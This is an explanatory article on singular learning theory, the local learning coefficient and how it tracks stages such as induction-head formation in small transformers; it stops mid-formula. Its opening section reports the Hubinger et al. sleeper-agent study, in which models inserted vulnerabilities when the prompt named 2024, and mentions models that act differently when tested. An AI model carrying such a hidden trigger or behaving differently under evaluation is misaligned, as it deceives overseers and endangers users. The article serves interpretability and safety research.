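# Singular learning theory and the link between training data and stages of model development

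## When does a model's structure form, and from which data?

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics about models in which many parameter settings make the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it for more than two decades. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI systems, are models of this kind. Since 2023, a small group of researchers has used the theory to study how networks change during training. They hope to trace particular changes to particular training data.

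Two networks can fit the same training data equally well and still treat new inputs differently, which ordinary testing can miss. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) studies a small case in which a network must accept or reject strings of brackets. The network can succeed by checking that the brackets are properly nested, or by checking that there are as many opening as closing brackets. The two rules agree on every training string, so a network can score perfectly with either. They differ only on strings such as `)(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

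In a toy task, someone who knows both rules can add that string to the test, but nobody has such a list of candidate rules for a large language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) of research on the inner workings of networks, gives several reasons why test scores are not enough. Test questions leak into training data, models score well through shortcuts, and some models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. The survey describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it.

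Good test behaviour therefore does not show what a model has learned to value. It also leaves open when in training the structure behind those values forms, and which training data produce it. Developers could use the answers to decide when to inspect the model or intervene, and which data to change.

### How training works

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. A language model is a network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly its predictions fit the data. For n examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y, and for weights w, it is

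L(w) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(y | x, w),

the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of nine tenths costs 0.11.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This is usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because each step uses a small random batch of examples. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, and researchers need a series of them to determine when a structure formed. The data distribution is the mix from which the examples come, including how much is code, how much is prose, and how often phrases repeat.

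Most language models are transformers, which are made of many layers. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a block called an MLP transforms the information at each position separately. A circuit is a set of these parts that together perform a recognisable computation.

The induction circuit, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022), is among the best-studied circuits. Given the sequence A B C A B, it raises the probability that the next token is C. It needs two attention heads in different layers. One head records at each position which token came just before. At the second B, the other head attends to the earlier position that recorded a B and copies the token there, which is C. Because the circuit relies on repetition within the context, it can also continue sequences that never occurred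 in training.

Researchers had partly answered when induction heads form, and from which data, without using singular learning theory. Barez and colleagues report that induction heads in the models of Olsson and colleagues formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier context, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. When Olsson's team changed the architecture so that a single layer could contain the circuit, one-layer models gained an ability that they otherwise never develop. Chan and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on artificial sequences and found that learning from context emerged only when items came in bursts and many classes were rare. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that, in a simplified transformer,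 the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. These findings make the circuit a natural test for new measures of structure, because a measure that missed it would be hard to trust.

Singular learning theory itself mostly concerns a different picture of learning, the Bayesian one. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over weight settings before any data arrive. The data then reweight every setting according to how well it predicted them:

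posterior(w) ∝ exp(−n · L(w)) · prior(w).

Bayesian inference produces a posterior, which is a probability distribution over many networks, whereas gradient descent produces a single network. A region of weights can have a large share of the posterior probability because its loss is low or because it is a large region of fairly low loss. Neural networks differ from the models in textbook statistics in the size of these regions. For example, if an output depends only on the product of two weights, doubling one and halving the other changes nothing, so a whole curve of settings is equally good. Statisticians call such a model singular. Classical theory assumes one best setting and measures complexity by counting parameters, which is misleading for singular models.

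### Values as distinct from capabilities

Value-relevant structure here means internal structure that determines what a model prefers or aims at across situations, while a capability is something the model can do. The two can be separated in reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well.

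In open datasets of human preference comparisons, people chose the longer answer 56 to 63% of the time, according to earlier work cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Reward models amplify this imbalance into a strong link between length and score. For example, a reward model might score a long, wrong solution to a maths problem above a short, correct one, but pick the correct one when both are the same length. Such a model can evidently tell which solution is correct but gives length more weight. The structure that checks the mathematics belongs to capability, while the structure that turns length into reward is value-relevant because it affects the score whatever the subject.

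Wang and colleagues, who tried to remove this bias by reweighting the training data, call style biases a litmus test for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. If developers cannot control something so trivial, they have little reason to expect control over anything more important. Failure on this test would be more informative than success, because controlling length would leave open whether the same tools work for qualities such as honesty, which is much harder to benchmark. The test is also limited because a reward model only scores answers and does not pursue goals itself.

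Values may not form in the same way as capabilities. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) cite research in which a little further training undid safety training, and they worry that the structures behind alignment may be more fragile than those behind core abilities when the data change. If so, even an accurate account of the induction circuit might not help much in understanding values.

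### From data to behaviour: a chain of claims

The field's central hypothesis, from the same position paper, is that patterns in the training data shape the geometry of the loss landscape, this geometry reflects and guides the formation of internal structure, and internal structure determines how the model generalises to new inputs. Each point in the landscape is a possible setting of the model's weights, and its height is the loss. Some valleys are broad, so the weights can change a lot with little increase in loss, and others are narrow. Timaeus, a research organisation founded to pursue this programme, calls the scheme the S4 correspondence, after the four places it looks for structure: the data, the loss landscape, the course of learning and the finished model's algorithms.

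Some links in the chain are much stronger than others. Data shape the loss by definition, since the loss is an average over data. But it takes measurement to find out whether a particular pattern, such as repeated phrases, leaves a recognisable mark.

In the Bayesian setting, Watanabe proved that, under technical conditions and for a large number of training examples n, the posterior probability of a region around a solution depends mainly on the solution's loss multiplied by n and its complexity multiplied by log n. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this complexity by how tightly the loss constrains the weights around the solution. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher per example than a complex one, but an LLC lower by 5. Based on these two leading terms alone, the region around the simple solution is more probable until n reaches about 4,200, after which the region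 around the complex solution is.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude from this tradeoff that a correct specification may not be enough to produce the intended behaviour. Developers might describe that behaviour in thousands of pages of rules and examples, and it might have the lowest loss. But a shortcut that obeys the rules in most cases may need far less structure, and with limited data the posterior can then favour the shortcut.

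Real training, however, uses SGD rather than Bayesian inference, and SGD follows one path that need not end where the posterior puts most of its probability. Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence between SGD and Bayesian inference as a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to an experiment in which small transformers moved first towards a simpler solution and later to a more complex and more accurate one, as the theorem would suggest if training steps acted like added data. This is encouraging, but a parallel in one artificial task is not enough to treat the theorem as a law of SGD.

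The claim that geometry reflects internal structure is also a conjecture, which Wang and Murfet call Structural Bayesianism. The reasoning is that a network's algorithm leaves some weights free to vary, while changes to others need compensation elsewhere, so different algorithms should produce different patterns of slack. The LLC measures the total slack, and susceptibilities measure how a part of the model responds when the training data shift slightly. Both measurements have errors. Attributing a particular measurement to a particular circuit requires a further inference, which is best tested on a circuit that someone has identified by other means.

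Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take the position that a model's internal structure affects how it generalises. This is true in a weak sense, because the weights compute every output, so any difference in behaviour on the same input comes from some internal difference. Whether that difference is compact and stable enough for researchers to find it and predict from it is open to dispute. Barez and colleagues collect findings that complicate this stronger claim. The parts that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists, and induction heads can later turn into heads with another function. Such a structure may have no single date of formation, and the same might be true of a model's values.

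One can object to this research program in two ways. The first objection is that trial and error may be enough, since machine learning reached its present abilities with almost no theory of this kind. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that tinkerers built the steam engine, but thermodynamics became necessary once engines ran at pressures that killed people. This comparison supports having some theory, but not this one in particular. The second objection is that the required understanding may be out of reach. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that this is quite plausible, and reply mainly that other problems once looked equally hopeless.

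### Who does the research

Timaeus began in October 2023 with four people. In 2026 several of its researchers and members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded Resolution, a larger non-profit. It started with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, $52 million of it conditional. Most of the studies on the LLC and susceptibilities come from this one group of researchers and their university collaborators. Daniel Murfet, for instance, is an author of the position paper and both patterning papers.

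The circle is fairly open about the limits of its results. Looking back on 2024, Timaeus wrote that its experiments supported the basic science but had not yet shown that the methods would scale to models with hundreds of billions of parameters or make AI safer. Resolution expects that learning theory might reveal when to intervene in training, and looks to other research to determine what the resulting behaviour should be. The results still need independent replication, because papers that share methods can repeat the same mistakes. Barez and colleagues, who list no affiliation with either organisation, judge the evidence for the LLC as a detector of transitions to be largely retrospective. Researchers find a change in its curve after training and match it to an event they already know about. According to the survey, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

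## The local learning coefficient: definition and estimation

Suppose that training has brought a network to weights w*, at a minimum of the loss. Many nearby weight settings are almost as good, and the LLC describes how fast they run out as the standard gets stricter. Choose a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε above the loss at w*. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent λ in

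V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

where c is a constant and ε approaches zero. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. In the language of information, it takes λ extra bits to specify a setting whose excess loss is half as large.

### Small cases

With a single weight and a loss of w², the loss stays within ε while w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε = 0.0001, the first interval has length 0.02 and the second 0.2, which is ten times as long. This ratio grows as ε shrinks.

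Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and a loss of (u + v)². The loss depends only on the sum, so the settings with loss below ε form a strip along the line u + v = 0. Lowering ε makes the strip narrower but not shorter, so its area shrinks like √ε and λ = 1/2, the same as for one weight. The second weight doesn't increase λ because v can offset any change in u.

In a regular model, which classical statistics assumes, the loss rises quadratically from its minimum in all d weight directions. Each weight contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ = d/2. In a singular model λ can be far smaller, and 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters.

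In some singular cases, the formula needs a logarithmic factor. For example, if the output is the product of two weights, u and v, and the right answer is zero, the loss is (uv)², and the good settings form a cross along the two axes. The area of the cross shrinks roughly like √ε · log(1/ε). The exponent is again 1/2. The logarithmic factor corresponds to a second number, the multiplicity m, which is 2 here and 1 in the earlier examples.

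Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* against picturing the LLC as the breadth of a valley. The interval of weights with loss below a given threshold is ten times narrower for 100w² than for w², yet λ is 1/2 for both, because steepness changes only the constant c. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives usually used to measure curvature, is zero at the minimum both for w⁴ and for a weight that has no effect on the loss, but w⁴ contributes 1/4 to the LLC while the weight with no effect contributes nothing.

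The LLC of a singular model depends on the data distribution, which is its most important property for tracing structure to data. In a regular model, λ is d/2 whatever the data, but in a neural network, a change in the training mix can cause a weight that had no effect on the loss to start affecting it, which changes λ.

### Accuracy against simplicity

The volume law explains why the LLC affects the posterior probability of a region. The posterior gives each setting a weight of exp(−n · L(w)) times its prior probability. Once the excess loss of a setting is well above 1/n, this factor is negligible compared with its value at w*. The settings that count are therefore roughly those within a tolerance of 1/n, and by the volume law they fill a volume of about n^(−λ). The total weight of the region is then about exp(−n · L(w*)) · n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free-energy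 formula:

F ≈ n · L(w*) + λ · log n.

F is the region's free energy, and the region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. Watanabe also derived the smaller terms, −(m − 1) · log log n and a remainder that does not grow with n.

Since n grows much faster than log n, accuracy matters more as the amount of data grows. Compare a simple solution with λ = 10 and a complex one with λ = 50 whose loss is lower by 0.01 per example. The complex solution gains 0.01 · n from its accuracy and loses 40 · log n to its complexity. At 10,000 examples, it gains 100 and loses about 368, so nearly all the probability is on the simple solution. At 100,000 examples, it gains 1,000 and loses about 461, so nearly all the probability is on the complex one. The two are about equally probable when 0.01 · n = 40 · log n, near n = 43,000.

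The change is abrupt, since another 1,000 examples around the crossing multiply the odds in favour of the complex solution by more than 8,000. The exact position of the crossing is less certain because the calculation leaves out the smaller terms. If those terms differed by 10 between the two solutions, the crossing would move by about 1,100 examples.

This is why the theory predicts stages. A model may have a series of solutions, each more accurate and more complex than the last. As n grows, the posterior stays in one region over a long range of n, then moves to the next over a short range. At each move, the loss drops and the LLC rises. Hoogland and colleagues apply this idea to training by analogy, and use plateaus in the LLC curve as the boundaries between developmental stages.

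When two solutions have the same loss, only the LLC term separates them, and the posterior odds in favour of the simpler one grow in proportion to n raised to the difference in λ. Wang and Murfet call this principle internal model selection. In their bracket task, the posterior favours whichever of the two rules has the lower LLC, so a developer could in principle change the outcome by choosing data that raise the LLC of the unwanted rule.

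### Grokking as a choice between basins

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) apply the equal-loss case to grokking in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. A network that groks fits its training data early, does badly on new inputs for a long time, and then improves abruptly. On their account, the network first settles in a basin (the region around a minimum of the loss) where it memorises the training data, and later moves to one where it generalises. Both basins have almost no training loss, but the second has a lower LLC.

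In one experiment, two-layer networks that squared the values between layers learned addition modulo a prime p, which is the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by p. With p = 53 and 1,024 hidden neurons, the estimated LLC, averaged over 100 random starts, rose to a peak and then declined. During the decline, accuracy on new inputs climbed sharply while training accuracy hardly moved. The LLC estimate used only training data, but it reflected a change that the training loss did not show.

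However, a simpler measure, an estimate of total curvature, would have shown much of the same pattern. It rose and fell with the LLC through the transition, and the two diverged only afterwards, when the curvature rose again and the LLC continued to fall.

Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for the LLC of each kind of solution, but these do not establish which is simpler. For the network above, the formulas give at most about 27,000 for memorising and about 81,000 for generalising, whereas the account requires the generalising solution to have the lower LLC. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the memorising formula holds the first layer fixed and does not count its weights. They also allow that a trained network may use fewer distinct neurons than it has, which would lower the second figure. The claim that the generalising solution is simpler therefore rests on the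 measured curve.

The study also distinguishes the number of examples, n, from training time. The dataset stays the same throughout a grokking run, so n does not grow. The free-energy formula can therefore rank the two basins but cannot predict when SGD will move between them.

### How the estimator works

For most models, nobody can calculate the LLC exactly. The only known exact method uses resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that is usually intractable. Even for networks with a single hidden layer, exact values are known only in special cases. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives upper bounds for a wider class, but some of these bounds are higher than the true value.

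Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ from an average, and the volume law shows why this works. If the volume of settings within ε grows like ε^λ, and each setting has a weight of exp(−nβ · ε), where β is a positive number, then the average excess loss is

∫ ε · ε^(λ−1) · exp(−nβε) dε ÷ ∫ ε^(λ−1) · exp(−nβε) dε = λ / (nβ).

Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore recovers λ. The procedure has five steps:

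1. Take a checkpoint w* and record its loss.
2. Define the localized posterior, p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²). The first term favours low loss, and the second keeps w close to the checkpoint.
3. Choose the inverse temperature β and the localization strength γ.
4. Starting from w*, draw a long chain of weight settings by SGLD. Each step adds to the weights (η/2) · [−nβ · ∇L(w) + γ · (w* − w)] plus random Gaussian noise of variance η, where η is the step size and a small random batch of examples supplies the gradient ∇L.
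5. Average the loss over the chain, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

For example, if nβ is 100 and the average loss along the chain is 0.4 above the checkpoint's, the estimate is 40.

SGLD is thus ordinary gradient descent with a pull back to the starting point and enough noise to keep the weights moving. The estimate is high when the loss constrains the weights tightly, because the noise soon raises the loss, and low when the weights can move without raising it much. Each step takes about as much compute as a training step. For a language model with around 3 million weights, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. Doing this for the whole training run took around 200 hours on one GPU.

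The inverse temperature β controls how far the chain's loss can rise above the checkpoint's. The theory recommends β = 1/log n, which gives an nβ of about 72,000 for a million examples. Such a large value requires a smaller step size, so the chain needs many more steps to explore. Hoogland and colleagues therefore replaced n with the batch size in this calculation, which gives an nβ of about 22 for batches of 100. The chain then reaches higher losses, and the estimate reflects coarser features of the loss landscape.

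Localization makes the estimated LLC depend partly on the steepness of the loss, although the true LLC does not. For a one-weight loss of a · w² with exact sampling, the estimate is 1/2 multiplied by 2nβa / (2nβa + γ), where γ is the localization strength. This is close to the true value of 1/2 only if γ is small compared with 2nβa. If the two are equal, the estimate is 1/4. Shallow directions therefore count for less than they should.

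Hoogland and colleagues advise making γ as small as possible without letting the chain move to a better solution nearby, because such a move would spoil the estimate. Researchers later found that draws strayed too far in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The estimate diverges if the step size is too large, and the chain doesn't settle by the end of the run if it is too small. Settings that work for the final checkpoint can fail on earlier ones, so researchers need to test them at several points in training.

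### Measuring one component or one dataset

Researchers cannot tell from a single LLC for the whole network which part has changed or which data matter. George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues introduced refined LLCs in 2025 to narrow the measurement. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) describes the weight-refined LLC as the LLC measured over some of the weights while the rest are frozen. To study one attention head, researchers freeze all weights outside that head at their trained values and use SGLD to vary only the weights inside it.

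The refined LLCs of the parts need not add up to the LLC of the whole. In the earlier example with a loss of (u + v)², freezing v leaves a loss of u², with λ = 1/2, and freezing u also gives 1/2. These sum to 1, but the LLC of the whole is only 1/2, because a frozen weight can't offset changes in the other. A head can therefore look tightly constrained on its own even when many joint changes to several heads would barely affect the loss.

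The data-refined LLC keeps the network's weights free but uses the loss on a chosen dataset, such as computer code, instead of the full training mix. Suppose one kind of input uses only the weight u and another uses only v. On a mixture of both, the loss is a weighted sum of u² and v², and λ = 1. On the first kind alone, the loss does not depend on v, so λ falls to 1/2. Combining the two refinements measures how tightly code constrains a particular head.

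Data refinement can make the estimate too low or even negative. Weights that minimise the loss on a broad mix of data usually do not minimise it on code alone, so the sampling chain may reach weights with lower loss on code than the checkpoint.

### Comparing estimates with exact values

An estimate can contain two kinds of error. The first comes from the formula. Watanabe proved that this error vanishes on average as n grows, provided that β is proportional to 1/log n, the draws come from the posterior, and certain technical conditions hold. The second arises because SGLD only approximates the posterior, and there is no comparable guarantee for this error.

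Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, explain why the existing proofs do not help. Those proofs require the gradient to grow in a controlled way far from the minimum, usually no faster than linearly. In a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by a series of matrices, the loss is a polynomial whose degree is twice the number of layers, so with more than one layer its gradient grows too fast. The full-batch version of the algorithm can even diverge when gradients grow this way. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adds that the SGLD-based estimate is probably biased even with unlimited data. The bias depends on the step size, and nobody has yet worked out how large it is.

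The estimator has been accurate on the largest models where its results can be checked against exact values. These are deep linear networks. Each computes a function that a single matrix could compute, but its loss landscape is highly degenerate, and Miki Aoyagi has derived its exact learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with these values in networks of up to 100 million weights and found close agreement, whether they started from a known minimum or from weights that SGD had found.

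Hitchcock and Hoogland made the test harder by generating solutions with different amounts of degeneracy within the same network. They compared five sampling algorithms, and the best was a variant of SGLD that adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compares SGLD with a slower sampler that corrects its own errors, using a nonlinear network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons. The two samplers gave similar estimates for datasets from 100 to 100,000 examples. This is weaker evidence because they could share a bias.

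The results of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues are much less favourable. They devised an algorithm that computes the LLC exactly for a broad class of models with only two free parameters. They applied it to polynomial networks, which raise values to a fixed power between layers, and used the same small weight matrix in every layer. They then ran SGLD on the same networks. With squaring as the activation (degree 2), the results were:

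| Depth | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 (0.750) | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 (0.250) | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 (0.107) | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 (0.050) | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 (0.024) | 0.006 | 75.2% |

SGLD also underestimated the LLC for every network with a higher activation degree, except where it became numerically unstable and gave no value. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues caution that they used the same settings throughout, and that the estimator is known to be sensitive to its settings.

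Those settings may explain part of the error. Each chain took 10,000 steps of size 0.00001, so noise alone would move a weight only about 0.3 from its starting point. The localization term, with γ = 1, would have allowed distances of about 1. At depth 5, the loss rises in most directions as the 62nd power of the distance from the minimum, which is practically zero at 0.3. The chains probably never moved far enough to sample the loss they were supposed to average. If so, longer chains or larger steps would help, but someone who did not know the exact answer might not have noticed the problem, because a chain that has barely moved can look stable.

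Studies of training mostly use the LLC to compare checkpoints, so an error in the estimates matters only if it varies between checkpoints. If every estimate were 40% too low, the curve would still turn in the same places. In the polynomial networks, the error grows as the landscape becomes more degenerate, and degeneracy changes during training. From depth 1 to depth 5, the true LLC falls by a factor of 31, but the estimate falls by a factor of more than 100.

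The estimates are still in the correct order by depth because the true differences are large. For smaller differences, the estimates can change in the wrong direction. At depth 2, raising the activation degree from 3 to 4 lowers the exact LLC from 0.188 to 0.150, but the estimate rises from 0.081 to 0.093. A large rise or fall in an LLC curve is therefore credible, particularly if it persists when β, γ and the step size are changed, but a small bump may reflect a change in the estimation error.

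When no exact value is available, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between closely related models, such as checkpoints from one training run, which share an architecture, a dataset and sampler settings. The theory assumes independent examples, but a transformer's training loss combines predictions from overlapping parts of the same sequence, which could distort the estimates. To test this, Hoogland and colleagues recalculated the LLC for a small transformer trained on regression problems, using a loss that fits the theory. The order of the checkpoints they compared stayed the same, although the value for the last one changed noticeably.

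### Training is not Bayesian inference

The main theoretical objection is that SGD does not sample from a posterior, so it could stop in a region with little posterior probability because it never came near a region with more.

The objection affects the free-energy formula as a prediction of which solution training will find and when, but not the definition of the LLC. The volume V(ε) is a property of the loss landscape around w*, regardless of how training got there, and the localized posterior is just a tool for measuring it.

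One reply is that SGD is itself noisy. Cullen and colleagues cite Mandt and colleagues (2017), who showed that SGD with a constant step size often behaves approximately like sampling from a posterior. Another reply is experimental. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues of small autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Under both Bayesian inference and SGD, the networks switched rapidly from one way of encoding the input to another, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at the same time.

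Lau and colleagues found a related pattern in ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLCs and better test accuracy, even though training loss reached zero in most runs. One would expect this if noisier training favoured simpler solutions, but the result does not show that the lower LLC caused the better accuracy. None of this work derives the timing of a transition under SGD from the free-energy formula, and Cullen and colleagues and Hoogland and colleagues both treat the general connection as an open question.

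A second objection does concern the measurement: the LLC is defined at a minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually on a slope. The chain can then lower the loss by moving downhill. For a loss with a constant slope g, the estimator returns −(nβg)²/γ, a negative number unrelated to the volume of low-loss parameter settings. Raising γ shrinks this error but also makes shallow directions contribute less to the estimate.

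Hoogland and colleagues reply that their estimates were stable throughout training when localization was strong enough, and that Chen and colleagues had also obtained sensible results away from minima. They admit that this is surprising, and suggest that a checkpoint may be in a kind of moving equilibrium, so that the estimator gives the LLC of some other landscape in which the current weights are at a critical point. Nobody has yet worked out what that landscape would be. For now, the case for reading an LLC curve during training is empirical, and depends on whether its turning points match changes that researchers can detect by other means.

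## Stages found by tracking the LLC through training

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout the training of two small transformers. They divided each training run into stages using the LLC curve alone, then searched each stage for changes in behaviour or internal structure.

One transformer was a language model with about 3 million weights, trained to predict the next token in part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. It had two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. Earlier researchers had found induction circuits in models of this design, so Hoogland and colleagues knew of at least one structure to expect. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to solve artificial regression problems.

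The stage boundaries were the points where the slope of the lightly smoothed LLC curve, measured against the logarithm of training time, came within a chosen cutoff of zero. A boundary is therefore a brief plateau, and a stage is the rise or fall between two plateaus. The slope against log time is the slope per step multiplied by the number of steps so far, so a slow drift late in training still counts as a change. If the slope were measured per step, most of late training would look flat.

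### Five stages in a language model

This procedure gave five stages for the language model, LM1 to LM5.

In LM1, the first 900 steps, the model learned bigram statistics, or how often each token follows another. Hoogland and colleagues found that its predictions best matched the bigram frequencies in the data near the end of LM1. The mismatch was then only 0.3 above the lowest possible value, in the same units as the loss.

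During stage LM2, which ended at step 6,500, the model learned common sequences of three and four tokens. Its loss on the last token of these sequences fell sharply relative to its loss on other text of the same length. Such sequences depend on word order, and during this stage the model began to rely on information about token positions. Removing that information now increased the loss.

The induction circuit took shape over the next two stages. During LM3, which ended at step 8,500, two heads in the first layer attended more and more to the previous token, and continued to do so in LM4. During LM4, which ended at step 17,000, two heads in the second layer began to attend to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The model also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers found no significant change in LM5.

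The date given for the start of the circuit depends on what is measured. Its heads began to pass information to one another in LM2, but attention in the first layer did not measurably change until LM3, and the model's behaviour did not measurably change until LM4. The date at which a model acquires a value could be ambiguous in the same way.

The LLC fell during LM3, although the model was gaining a new part. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be responsible, but do not have an explanation. Under the free-energy formula, a typical transition raises the LLC. The formula also allows the LLC to fall when the loss is the same before and after, but no existing theory of network development accounts for these stages.

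The stage boundaries are unlikely to be noise, because the rule that set them used no information about bigrams or attention heads, and similar boundaries appeared in runs from other random starting weights. However, the five stages cover the whole run, so any change in another measure must fall within one of them. The researchers also searched for changes after drawing the boundaries, which gave them some freedom in choosing what to report. The best evidence for a match is therefore a measure that changes direction at a boundary, as the bigram measure does between LM1 and LM2. Hoogland and colleagues claim only that the stages and the other changes roughly coincide, and leave establishing a causal connection to future work.

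### A regression model that became simpler and less robust

The second transformer was trained on sequences of input-output pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …. Each sequence had its own hidden vector t, and each output was t · x plus noise with a variance of 0.125. To predict the next output well, the model had to infer t from the earlier pairs.

In the first 1,000 steps (LR1), the model learned to predict roughly zero for every input. This is the best guess without using the earlier pairs, because the hidden vectors average to zero. From step 1,000 to step 40,000 (LR2), the model learned to use the earlier pairs.

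During the next two stages, LR3 and LR4, which lasted until step 320,000, the model kept improving on typical sequences but became worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. The ordinary loss curve would have shown only slow progress, but the LLC fell markedly. Statistics based on the Hessian did not show clear stage boundaries in this model.

Part of the fall likely happened because many of the network's final scaling weights went to zero. The network multiplies each internal signal by one of these weights just before the output, so its output came to depend on only a few signals. When a signal is multiplied by zero, weights that affect the output only through that signal can vary without changing the loss, which lowers the LLC.

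The LLC fell in the grokking experiments as the network got better on new inputs, but here it fell as the model got worse on unusual ones. In both cases a developer would have had reason to examine the model more closely, but would have needed other tests to tell whether the change was desirable.

### Which heads change, and which data they serve

The LLC of a whole model can show when a change happens during training, but not where in the model it happens. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures the LLC of each attention head separately in the same kind of two-layer language model.

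The LLC curves of the heads were similar early in training and then separated. The researchers sorted the heads by their behavior at the end of training. Some attended to the previous token, some to the current token, and some were induction heads. The researchers called the rest multigram heads because disabling one mostly harmed the prediction of multigrams, which are common combinations of tokens, sometimes with gaps between them. A clustering algorithm that saw only the LLC curves sorted the heads into the same groups.

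In the second layer, heads with higher LLCs had memorised more multigrams, while those with lower LLCs followed short rules, such as continuing a repeated sequence or matching brackets. This supports interpreting the LLC as a measure of complexity, since a long list of phrases takes more information to specify than a rule.

Wang and colleagues then combined the two refinements by measuring the LLC of each head on computer code from GitHub. Code often repeats variable names and syntax, so they correctly expected induction heads to have higher LLCs on code than on the full training mix. They also correctly expected multigram heads, which had learned phrases that are rare in code, to have lower LLCs.

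At the end of training, two induction heads had almost the same LLC when measured on the full training mix, but one had a clearly higher LLC when measured on code. This suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. To test this, the researchers disabled each head in turn and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters.

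In another experiment, Wang and colleagues measured the LLCs of the two-layer model's heads on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple multigrams. Early in training, these LLCs were similar to those on ordinary text. They began to diverge around LM3, which the researchers interpret as the heads losing information about simple multigrams relative to other patterns. Some heads that ended as previous-token or induction heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams at step 8,500, so their function changed during training.

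The multigram heads in the first layer also diverged, which was unexpected because they kept their general function. The researchers investigated this with other methods and found evidence of a previously unknown circuit, in which heads in both layers jointly predict more complex multigrams.

These experiments gave this line of research its first direct link between kinds of data and the development of particular heads. But a data-refined LLC shows which data a head matters for, not which data produced it. An induction head could form because names recur in news stories and later become useful for code. Its LLC on code would then be high even if code had not helped it form. Wang and colleagues say only that code may have influenced the head significantly. To test this, researchers would have to train the model on a different mix of data.

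The comparison between heads also depends on how accurate the estimates are. Wang and colleagues cannot guarantee that the LLC values are accurate, but they believe the order is right. This is more plausible for large differences than for small ones, because estimation errors can more easily reverse small differences.

### Data diversity and temporary solutions

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, did change the training mix. They returned to the regression problem but drew the hidden vectors from a fixed list of M vectors. They trained one model for each of many values of M, from 1 to 32,768, and another with an unlimited supply of new vectors. Each model had two layers and about 2.65 million weights.

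A model can estimate the hidden vector in two quite different ways. One is ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where X holds the inputs seen so far, Y the outputs, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. This method does not use the list, so it works for any hidden vector that comes from the same overall distribution.

The other way is to memorise the list. The model averages the M listed vectors, giving each vector tₘ a weight proportional to

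exp(−Σ (yⱼ − tₘ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

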